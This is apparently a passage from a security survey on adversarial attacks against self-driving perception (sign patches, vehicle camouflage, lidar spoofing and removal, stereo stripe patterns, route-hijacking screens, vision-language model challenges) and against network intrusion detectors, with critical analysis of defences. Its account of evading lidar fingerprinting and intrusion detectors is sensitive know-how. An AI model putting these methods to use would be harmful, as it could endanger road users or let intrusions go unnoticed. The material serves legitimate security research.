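Wang, Xie and colleagues then rescored the three hiding attacks on research detectors. They measured how often each printed attack hid a stop sign at distances of up to 30 metres. They used these rates to estimate the chance that the sign would stay hidden during the whole approach, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and storage times of up to one second.

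| Attack | Frames hidden, detector used for the design | Whole approach, same detector | Frames hidden, six other detectors | Whole approach, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The estimates depend heavily on the distance at which each attack works least well. Against the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The estimates are probably too low because they multiply the rates as if the rates were independent, but a car would still have had many chances to recognise the sign.

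The new measure, estimated success over the whole approach, raises the scores of appearing attacks. SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. Against the detector used for the design, this version worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success over the whole approach was 87.6%, nearly twice as high. Against the six other detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for creating a false sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one.

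### False signs in two commercial vehicles

A later experiment on real cars fits this prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce patterns that look like graffiti or logos but are labeled as traffic signs by detectors. They drove two commercial vehicles past printed patterns ten times per test and cleared any stored signs between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs.

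The patterns fooled people less often than they fooled cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such a pattern was a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. However, only 41% thought the pattern was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might notice something odd.

Darkness weakened some of the patterns. The false stop sign fooled a research detector in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The lower rate could still be enough to fool a car that stores the signs it detects. The road tests checked only the display, not whether either car would brake. In a simulator, the false stop sign made a vehicle stop in all ten runs.

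### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Published success rates for hiding attacks probably overstate the danger to real vehicles. The rates usually count single frames, often from favourable positions, and most of the attacks tested on four commercial cars had no effect. Even when a detector fails, the vehicle may not drive differently. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that caused more than 70% of objects to go undetected could still fail to affect the complete driving system.

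But the results from four cars are poor evidence that other cars are safe. C2's stop-sign function failed every time against an attack that had transferred poorly between research models. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so outsiders can't tell which other cars share C2's weakness without testing them.

An attacker could also rent the same model of car and try several patterns in advance. The relevant figure is then the share of functions that at least one set-up defeated, which is one in five (20%), rather than the average over all set-ups (6.67%). Newer attacks may do better, since the three in the test date from 2018 to 2022. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes patches that are each designed against several detectors at once, because patches made for a single detector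 usually work poorly against others.

Frame-by-frame results may understate the danger of false signs. The 97% success rate comes from only two vehicles and a few signs, but it is direct evidence from commercial systems. The memory in three of the four cars tested earlier would also help such an attack.

### Lanes and road boundaries

Lane keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, is now standard on most new cars in the United States. According to *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), the share of vehicles with it rose from 1.4% in the 2015 model year to 86.3% in 2023. Outsiders can tell whether such a system reports a lane, but not what it perceives. Much of the research therefore uses public models. In earlier work by Sato and colleagues, patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could have reacted.

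Ordinary shadows and marks can also mislead lane detectors. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 14 kinds of natural disturbance, including reflections and tyre marks. These lowered lane detectors' accuracy by an average of 5.27%, and shadows lowered it most, by 7.20%.

An attacker can search for a harmful shadow instead of waiting for one to occur. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model that combines several cameras to draw a map of lane lines and road edges. The attack uses a diffusion model to search realistic versions of each scene, with different shadows or wet patches but the same road layout. The versions it found suppressed 57.7% of the road boundaries that the mapping model would otherwise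 have detected. PGD suppressed 72%, but it changes pixels directly, which an attacker at the roadside can't do. The search could also create false boundaries, an average of 1.88 per scene, while PGD failed at this.

Those results come from digital images, and the search requires the model's parameters. The researchers also drew rough copies of the patterns on a closed road. These made the model miss boundaries or detect false ones, as intended, so the effect doesn't depend on exact detail. This small case study can't show how often such an attack would work in traffic.

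Some patterns imitate solid objects. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested flat road paintings that look three-dimensional from a particular viewpoint. In a driving simulator, at 30 to 40 miles an hour, detectors began to report the false object when the car was about 8 metres away, which left roughly half a second to react. They didn't test the paintings on a real road.

### Camouflaged vehicles

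A patch on a car is visible from only some directions, so researchers have also designed patterns that cover the whole body. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) targeted models that merge images from six cameras into an overhead representation of the scene. Many models build such a representation before locating other vehicles, so the researchers attacked it directly, instead of the final detection scores, hoping the camouflage would transfer to other models.

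The test used a full-size Audi covered with the printed pattern and photographed with a six-camera rig. An attack counted as successful if a model detected the car in normal paint but not in camouflage. The success rate was 49.6% on the model used to design the pattern and averaged 51.18% on three others. The strongest earlier camouflage averaged 35.8% on the same three. All four were research models, and one of the three was a smaller version of the model used for the design.

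The camouflage's effect still depended on the viewpoint. In simulation, it lowered average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.618 to 0.191. But when the camouflaged car was in one direction, the score was 0.001 at 40 metres and 0.641 at 15 metres. An approaching vehicle might therefore fail to detect the car at first and then detect it at closer range.

Errors usually have to persist to affect driving, because tracking software can smooth out a single bad frame. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern that uses the changing viewpoint to shift a vehicle's detected position a little further in each frame. The path-prediction software then predicts that the vehicle is cutting into the lane. When they added the pattern digitally to recorded driving scenes, the planning software braked hard in up to 87.5% of cases. But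 for many types of scene, they designed and tested the pattern on the same recording, which makes success easier.

### Defences against physical patterns

Several defences try to find and remove a patch before the detector runs. Ma and colleagues tried three of them on their false signs. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still worked 83% of the time. The false signs looked so much like genuine ones that the defences tended to remove both or keep both.

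Filters that blur or compress the image work best against fine noise, but physical patterns can work without it. In experiments by Wang, Song and colleagues, three such defences recovered 54% to 81% of the boundaries that PGD had suppressed, but only 19% to 36% of those suppressed by realistic changes. JPEG compression made the car camouflage more effective, lowering the detection score from 0.191 to 0.113 at the strongest setting that Lyu and colleagues tried.

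Adversarial training looks more promising, but the evidence is limited. Lyu and colleagues retrained their main model on 500 images made with their camouflage, and its score on the camouflaged car rose from 0.191 to 0.615. This shows the model learned to recognise a car with that pattern, but an adaptive attacker could design a new pattern.

Another defence compares the outputs of two models that process the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a road test in which a printed stop sign fooled an object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A segmentation model, which outlines the objects in the image, still found the sign, and the disagreement revealed the attack. The printed pattern targeted only the object detector, so the road test doesn't show whether the defence would catch a pattern designed to fool both models.

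Some classifications can be proven robust to small patches. A system can classify many narrow strips of an image separately and take a vote. If a patch is narrow enough to touch at most 10 of 100 strips, it can change at most 10 votes, so it cannot alter the result when the winning class leads by more than 20. But each strip contains little information, which tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, and the proof doesn't cover a pattern that spreads over a whole car.

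Wang, Xie and colleagues note that when a vehicle remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hiding attacks only has to reveal the sign once, while a defence against false signs must work every time. If a false sign has 20 independent chances to be detected during an approach, a defence that stops it 90% of the time would still let it through at least once in 88% of approaches.

A manufacturer could make false signs harder to create by, for example, having the vehicle store a sign only after recognizing it five times. In the same calculation, this would cut the false sign's success rate from 88% to 4%, but it would raise the success rate from 12% to 96% for an attack that hides a real sign at 90% of moments.

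## Range sensors, sensor fusion and the vehicle's behaviour

Stickers and camouflage alter camera images, but a vehicle also has to measure distance, which it does with lidar, radar and stereo cameras. An attacker can falsify these measurements with laser light, radio waves or a striped pattern, so the data is often wrong before it reaches a neural network. Combining several sensors can defeat such an attack, depending on how the vehicle combines them.

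### How the sensors measure distance

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the reflection:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A lidar's laser pulse returns from a wall 30 metres away after 200 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around it. If an attacker's stronger pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point at 15 metres instead. With good timing, an attacker can add an object that isn't there or move the points of a real one. Many lidars discard points below a minimum distance, so an attacker can remove an object from the point cloud by moving its points into that zone.

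Automotive radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. Because an echo left the antenna earlier, its frequency is lower than that of the wave being sent when it returns, and the difference gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 15 megahertz per microsecond, a car 50 metres away produces a difference of 5 megahertz. An attacker who sends a false echo with a difference of 4 megahertz makes the car appear to be 40 metres away. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and reports that radar attacks have created phantom obstacles, made real vehicles vanish and falsified speeds. Only seven of the 48 studies attacked radar alone.

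A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how many pixels apart its positions are, which is called the disparity:

distance = focal length × gap between lenses / disparity

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres between the cameras, an object 7 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifting the match by one stripe in either direction fits the images about equally well. Disparities of 8, 12 and 16 pixels are then all plausible, and they correspond to distances of 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres.

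Bright lights can cause similar mismatches. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes projecting light so that the software pairs two different light sources, one from each image, and reports a nearby obstacle that doesn't exist.

### Lidar spoofing on old and new sensors

Until recently, nearly all lidar attacks targeted one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Attackers could inject about 200 points, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 a nearby car produces, so they needed a pattern that exploited some weakness in the object detector.

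Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, built a better spoofer with a carefully focused laser and more precise electronics. It injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's output from up to 10 metres away. The points landed within about 10 centimetres of their intended positions in a single scan, and within about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. That is accurate enough to imitate the shape of a whole car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector.

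The spoofer must synchronise this attack with the lidar's pulses. It detects them with a light sensor and uses the known scanning pattern to predict when the next ones will leave. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, and a shift of 100 nanoseconds would put a fake point 15 metres out of place. Others use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a coded pattern and rejecting echoes that don't match. The table shows how many points the researchers could inject into seven lidars. On the five newer ones, they fired pulses at random, at the highest useful rate.

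| Lidar | Generation | Points injected | Could the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Older | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c | Older | 9,711 | No, because it fires two pulses at once and fake points come in pairs |
| Livox Horizon | Newer | 19,182 | No, random timing |
| Helios 5515 | Newer | 3,203 | No, random timing |
| RealSense L515 | Newer | 321 | No, random timing |
| OS1-32 | Newer | 28 | No, random timing |
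| XT32 | Newer | 113 | No, fingerprinting |

The attack assumed in most earlier papers was possible only on the sensor those papers had used. This is a good reason to doubt that published injection attacks would work on current vehicles.

Hiding an object is easier, because the attacker doesn't need to control where the points go. Sato and colleagues fired pulses at a higher rate than the lidar's own, so at least one interfered with every measurement in the targeted direction. Each real point then moved to a random place or disappeared. This high-frequency removal attack needs no synchronisation, so random timing doesn't stop it, although fingerprinting did limit it. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars.

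### Spoofing a moving car

These experiments used stationary sensors at short range, whereas a roadside attacker has to keep a laser on a small sensor on the roof of a moving car. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) describes a system that does this. An infrared camera finds the lidar by the light it emits, and a motor turns the spoofer to follow it. The system could aim from 110 metres away.

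The researchers drove a car on a private road past a pedestrian who stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the spoofer. They made four runs at each of six speeds. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two newer lidars, the second of which has fingerprinting. Against the second lidar, they used an improved attack that fires only while the lidar is scanning the target. The laser can cool between these bursts and so fire much faster, which makes some pulses likely to match the lidar's secret pattern by chance.

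| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: detection without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

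The result for the Livox Horizon is strong, since its detector reliably found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres without an attack but rarely with one. If this lidar scans ten times a second, four runs give about 24 scans between 30 and 20 metres, so 96% means that the detector missed the pedestrian in all but about one of them.

The AT128 result is much harder to interpret at close range. At 20 to 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate may mean the attack had no effect. The researchers attribute the drop to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light and so didn't trigger the laser.

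They also attacked a self-driving vehicle that used the open-source software Autoware and the older VLP-32c lidar. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under the removal attack. In another test at 15 km/h, a wall of fake points made the vehicle stop and stay stopped until the attack ended. Both attacks succeeded at the system level, but neither involved a neural network, because the software detected obstacles by grouping nearby points.

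No test combined a newer lidar, a high speed and automated driving. A human drove in the 60 km/h tests, and the self-driving tests were slow and used an older sensor. The evidence makes a dangerous attack on a current vehicle plausible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one from start to finish.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of lasers to disrupt a lidar. This interference can disturb the sensor's receiving circuit and the parts that steer its beam.

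### Stripes that change the distance

In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that simple repeating patterns can control the distance that stereo cameras measure. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

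The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a real driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system then placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The researchers tested the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, at speeds up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels less than 6 metres in half a second.

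Not every repeating pattern fools a stereo camera. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeating design, 7 metres from the camera, gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres. The attack became effective only after the researchers optimised the pattern's structure. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their images, so the spacing of the stripes probably matters a great deal.

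Patches optimised against a particular stereo network transfer poorly to networks with other designs, according to *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025). A pattern that exploits the geometry common to all stereo matching is more likely to work on a camera whose software the attacker has never seen.

### Attacks without adversarial machine learning

The striped patterns and the lidar attacks need no gradients, substitute models or access to a network's parameters. An attacker therefore needs less expertise in machine learning, though aiming a laser at a moving car takes a lot of skill and equipment.

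Attacks that add or remove lidar points also change which defences can help. If an attack adds thousands of points in the shape of a car, a detector that reports a car has classified its input correctly, and training it to ignore such inputs would make it miss real cars. If an attack removes nearly all of a pedestrian's points, no detector that uses only the lidar can recover them. High robust accuracy, measured with small changes to the input, is therefore almost no evidence that a detector can withstand these attacks.

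A fence with regular bars can produce the same ambiguity as a pattern designed by an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, told the University of Florida that this makes the ambiguity a safety problem. Fixing the matching software protects the vehicle against both the fence and the attack.

Lidar is harder to fix. Random timing and fingerprinting exist mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and manufacturers could make both stronger, but a more complex fingerprint needs more pulses. Doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Making each pulse weaker avoids this but shortens the sensor's range.

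### Early and late fusion

The obvious remedy is to compare the lidar's data with data from a sensor that the attacker hasn't attacked. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their lists of objects. It might project each lidar box onto the camera image and match it to a camera box if the two overlap enough. In early fusion, the software combines raw data or low-level features first, and a single network detects objects in the result.

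Late fusion needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of real obstacles and report a false one in 1% of empty scenes, independently of each other. Suppose also that an attacker controls only the lidar.

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed, no attack | Obstacles missed when the attacker hides them from the lidar | Empty scenes with braking when the attacker adds a lidar object |
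|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 9.75% | 100% | 1% |
| Either sensor reports one | 0.25% | 5% | 100% |

Requiring two sensors to agree defeats most phantom objects but lets an attacker hide a real object by fooling only one of them. Accepting a report from either sensor makes real objects harder to hide but phantoms easier to create. With three sensors, a majority vote resists both attacks if only one sensor is fooled and the other two work well in the conditions. At night or in fog, the camera may miss a pedestrian, and an attacker would then need to fool only one other sensor to hide the pedestrian from the vehicle.

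A second lidar may not help. Sato and colleagues note that vehicles with several lidars usually point them at different areas to avoid interference, so only one may cover the pedestrian. An attacker could also use several spoofers.

The sensors' outputs can also be consistent with each other but wrong. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If an attacker adds fake lidar points on the line between the camera and a real car, the camera's box around the real car matches the fake lidar object, and the vehicle detects a car at the wrong distance. Researchers call this a frustum attack, after the cone-like region of space that a box in an image covers. Another study in the review used physical objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once.

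In early fusion, the network learns from training data how much weight to give each sensor, with no explicit rule for when the sensors disagree. If they nearly always agreed during training, the network may never have learned what to do when one of them is wrong.

### What researchers have tested

Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, tested attacks on fusion systems, and just a few of those coordinated attacks on several sensors. Fifteen studies included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather or lighting. None looked at attacks that degrade a sensor over months.

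Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. A recommendation of fusion in a paper's closing pages is therefore not independent evidence that it works.

The review's own experiment does little to fill the gap. Khan and colleagues pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added a matching cluster of lidar points. The model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. But the model was PointPillars, which the review lists among detectors that process lidar data, so the fake lidar points alone may have produced the result. The researchers also edited recorded data and assumed that an attacker could create the same effects with real equipment.

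### From a wrong measurement to a wrong manoeuvre

A perception error changes how the vehicle moves only if it persists through tracking, prediction and planning. Any of these stages may remove a brief error. Similarly, if a car remembers signs, detecting a sign once can make up for missing it in many other frames.

An error that lasts too long may leave the car no time to recover. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in the lane until the car is 20 metres away. If the car takes half a second to start braking, it covers 8 metres before it slows down and reaches the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

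*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lidar spoofing to cause errors in a robot's estimate of its own position. A vehicle with such errors could detect every object correctly and still steer towards the wrong place.

To see what an attack does to the whole vehicle, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions determine what its sensors receive next. In a recorded video, the next frame is the same whether the software brakes or not. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. In an end-to-end agent, a trained model goes from sensor data to a driving plan without separate modules for perception and planning.

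The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

The most damaging attack was Poltergeist, which uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. Sahu and colleagues simulated it by blurring the images.

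| Camera frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Blurring every camera frame lowered the scores by 98% to more than 99%, although the attack didn't alter data from the lidar or any other sensor. Transfuser was designed to fuse camera and lidar data, so this result is direct evidence that fusion doesn't necessarily protect a vehicle from an attack on one sensor. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits risky actions, which may explain why occasional blurring affected it less.

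The smaller differences in score are less reliable. All the scores come from a single 1,130-metre route. Interfuser timed out on that route without any attack, because it drove too cautiously, but scored a perfect 100 under some forms of electromagnetic interference. It scored 60 with severe interference in every frame, but 12.6 with the same interference in every fourth frame. Chance events in traffic can evidently change a score by tens of points, though they are unlikely to explain a fall from 100 to 0.13.

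### Steering a vehicle off its route

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that leads a vehicle to a destination of the attacker's choice, rather than into a crash, while it continues to drive normally. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. Before the attack, the researchers prepare a set of patterns, each meant to make the victim turn by a certain amount or go straight on. They optimise each pattern against the worst backgrounds and sensor readings they can find, so that it still works in rain or at night.

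During the drive, a rear-facing camera monitors how the victim vehicle responds. If the vehicle turns less sharply than intended, the screen switches to a stronger pattern, so no single pattern has to work perfectly.

In CARLA, the attack diverted the victim to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of original and false routes. It worked on two driving agents, one of which uses a vision-language-action model (a network that chooses driving actions from images and language). The researchers also ran it on a DonkeyCar, a small model car, but haven't shown that it works on a full-size vehicle. The stronger version of the attack assumes that the attacker has the victim's model or a similar one. A vehicle that compared its position with the planned route could at least detect the diversion, unless its navigation software simply calculated a new route whenever the vehicle left the planned one.

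### Vision-language driving models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can interpret a traffic scene and explain what a car should do. A challenge at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026 invited teams to attack such models. Each scene had pictures from six cameras and a set of questions about driving. Teams could alter the pictures and add text to the end of a question. An attack scored well if it moved the model's answers away from the reference answers while keeping the pictures close to the originals and the added text short. A second phase included a hidden model to test whether the attacks transferred to it.

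The leading teams mostly attacked the images, but this may reflect the scoring rules, which penalised added text, more than the models. Altering all six views together worked better than altering each one separately. Attacks on a model's internal features could transfer better to the hidden model than attacks on its final answers.

Words written into the camera images also misled the models. This is probably the most practical finding, since anyone can put up a sign with words on it. The challenge measured wrong answers but didn't test whether they would change how a vehicle drives.

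### Consistency checks and attack detectors

Many proposed defences check for contradictions between sensors or between successive moments. Sahu and colleagues' detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set of images with the previous one. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

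This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the detector was trained on the same three attacks. When the researchers analysed the images without training on the attacks, blurred images were partly separate from normal ones, but the other two kinds were mixed in with them, so a new attack might go unnoticed. The researchers also assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require impractically precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for the two attacks that use such signals, but not for the third, which changes the images digitally. An attacker who knows how the detector works may do much better, as with the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated.

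For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences didn't stop their patterns. They propose using similarity scores, which measure how well each possible match fits. Several almost equally good matches are a sign of a repeating pattern, so the software can suppress the false distance. The defence has to withstand an attacker who knows this and looks for a pattern that makes the wrong match fit clearly better than the right one.

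Sato and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could recognise a removal attack by the random scatter of points it leaves behind, and then slow down. They didn't build or test this check. It wouldn't detect a fake car made of neatly placed points, but random timing already makes such a car very difficult to inject on newer lidars.

Pulse fingerprinting is the clearest case of a defence tested against an attacker who knew about it. In stationary tests on two lidars with fingerprinting, the ordinary removal attack deleted at most about 20% of the points in the target area. A version designed to evade fingerprinting deleted 96% on one lidar and 100% on the other.

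## Evading network intrusion detectors

An intruder on a computer network has more control than an attacker trying to fool a car's sensors, who has to deal with distance, weather and a moving target. The intruder chooses which packets to send, but the packets have to follow the rules of their protocols, and the intrusion still has to work.

These two requirements make a small norm a poor limit on changes to network traffic. An intruder's changes don't have to be invisible. A port scan still works if it takes ten hours instead of ten minutes, so an intruder can change a flow's duration far more than a small norm allows. Other changes fit within a small norm but are impossible, such as raising a packet count from 10 to 10.1.

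### Changing one entry in a flow record

Suppose a flow has 10 packets, contains 1,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds. The flow record also gives the mean packet size, 100 bytes, and the rate, 500 bytes per second. An attack in feature space might triple only the mean packet size and thereby make the detector label the flow "benign". No real traffic could produce that record, because 10 packets with a mean size of 300 bytes contain 3,000 bytes, not 1,000.

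An intruder could reach a mean of about 300 bytes in several ways, but each also changes other entries. The table ignores packet headers.

| Change to the traffic | Packets | Total bytes | Duration | Mean packet size | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 2 s | 100 | 500 |
| Add 200 bytes of padding to every packet | 10 | 3,000 | 2 s | 300 | 1,500 |
| Add the padding and send more slowly | 10 | 3,000 | 6 s | 300 | 500 |
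| Send the same data in 3 packets | 3 | 1,000 | 2 s | 333 | 500 |

Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of the entries, and it raises an alarm if the score is above zero. The original flow scores 3. Every extra 100 bytes of mean packet size lowers the score by 2, every extra 100 bytes in total raises it by 0.1, and every extra 100 bytes per second raises it by 0.3. The detector ignores the packet count and the duration.

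Tripling only the mean would give 3 − 4 = −1, so the attack succeeds in feature space. Real padding gives 3 − 4 + 2 + 3 = 4, which is more suspicious than the original flow. Padding and slowing down gives 1, which still sets off the alarm. Sending the data in 3 packets gives about −1.7 and gets past the detector. Using so few packets would be useless for a port scan, which has to send at least one to every port it probes.

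### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four kinds of constraint on attacks that must produce a real object, such as a program or a stream of packets:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. An intruder can delay or pad their own packets but usually can't alter the target's replies.
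- Preserved semantics means that the object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same way, so the researchers check this with a set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This matters if an analyst might examine the traffic.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change must survive any processing before classification. If a firewall strips out padding, for example, padding achieves nothing.

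Satisfying these constraints often changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original record, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives

x + δ + η

For the padded flow, δ is the extra 200 bytes of mean packet size, and η is the extra 2,000 bytes in total and 1,000 bytes per second. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. In software, they are usually impossible to calculate in advance, so the attacker has to make a change and extract the features again to see them.

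Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the classifier. The attacker must find such a change and know how to produce it. Producing it is easy with digital images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

A detector would be safe from evasion if it correctly classified every record that a working attack could produce. Tests that put a small norm limit on changes to a record don't check this.

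The constraints don't necessarily stop an attacker either. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on Android malware, using a dataset of 170,000 apps. Their program copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and removed nothing, so the malicious part stayed intact. The modified apps evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes to make on average. The simulated attacker knew everything about the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker without that knowledge would do.

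### Attacks on flow records

Most experiments on intrusion detectors alter the flow record directly. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (network intrusion detection systems), Alatawi (2026) compared eight attacks on fifteen detectors, using about 6.3 million records, 18% of them malicious. Alatawi used one neural network as a substitute for all eight attacks, then gave the altered malicious records to the other detectors. An attack succeeded if a detector labelled the record "normal".

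The undefended detectors caught an average of 87% of attacks in ordinary test data and 67% in a test set that mixed altered and unaltered attacks. The paper puts the altered attacks' average success rate at 41% in the abstract and 56% in the results. The higher figure fits the detection rates better. It implies that the detectors caught 44% of altered attacks. The mixed set had 230,879 unaltered attacks and 205,224 altered ones, so catching 87% of the unaltered attacks and 44% of the altered ones would give 67% overall.

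| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 (0.41 in the abstract) |
| Combining several ordinary detectors | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Adversarial training of each detector | 0.25 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.03 |

Combining ordinary detectors hardly helped, probably because they had the same weaknesses. Records altered with PGD, which takes repeated steps along the gradient, evaded these combinations 98% of the time.

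The adversarially trained ensemble did far better, with an average attack success rate of 3%. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded, but the one that estimates gradients from a model's outputs succeeded 27% of the time. An attacker who could choose among the eight would use that one, so the average understates the risk.

The ensemble had also trained on examples of all eight attacks, made with the same substitute network. Another model classified altered records by attack with 97% accuracy, so the attacks evidently left recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned those traces and might miss an attack that left different ones. Alatawi tested only transfer attacks, none designed to defeat the ensemble.

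*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much stronger attacker, who has all of the detector's parameters. Its attack makes small adversarial changes to a record and uses a diffusion model to keep pulling it back towards realistic data, in order to get the record past a filter that removes adversarial examples before classification.

The table shows results for a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, the Australian dataset that Atif and Ali also used. The accuracy figures with the filter cover only the records it did not remove.

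| Attack | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.4% | 63.7% |
| NetDiffuser, using PGD | 67.5% | 48.3% |

The detector was 89.1% accurate before any attack. NetDiffuser does much less damage than PGD when there is no filter, but more when there is one. The filter makes NetDiffuser more harmful, presumably because it discards ordinary records and lets altered ones through. The filter still helps against an attacker who picks the best available method, since the lowest accuracy across all the attacks tested on this network was 16.4% without it and 46.6% with it.

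These figures don't show how many intrusions would go unnoticed, because accuracy falls whether a malicious flow is labelled benign or a benign flow is labelled malicious. NetDiffuser's attacker may want either error. Getting benign traffic blocked could be an attack in itself, since it would cut off legitimate users.

It is also unclear whether real traffic could produce NetDiffuser's records. The method changes only features that are weakly correlated with the others, but such features can still depend on each other. For example, the minimum packet size in a flow can't exceed the mean packet size, even if the two are only weakly correlated.

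Kumar and colleagues also showed that their altered records were statistically close to real ones. On UNSW-NB15, the order-1 Wasserstein distance from the original data was 0.017, compared with 0.111 for PGD. But statistical closeness does not guarantee that traffic could produce a record. For example, a record with 10 packets, 1,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 101 bytes is very close to a real one, but it is impossible because the mean must be 100 bytes.

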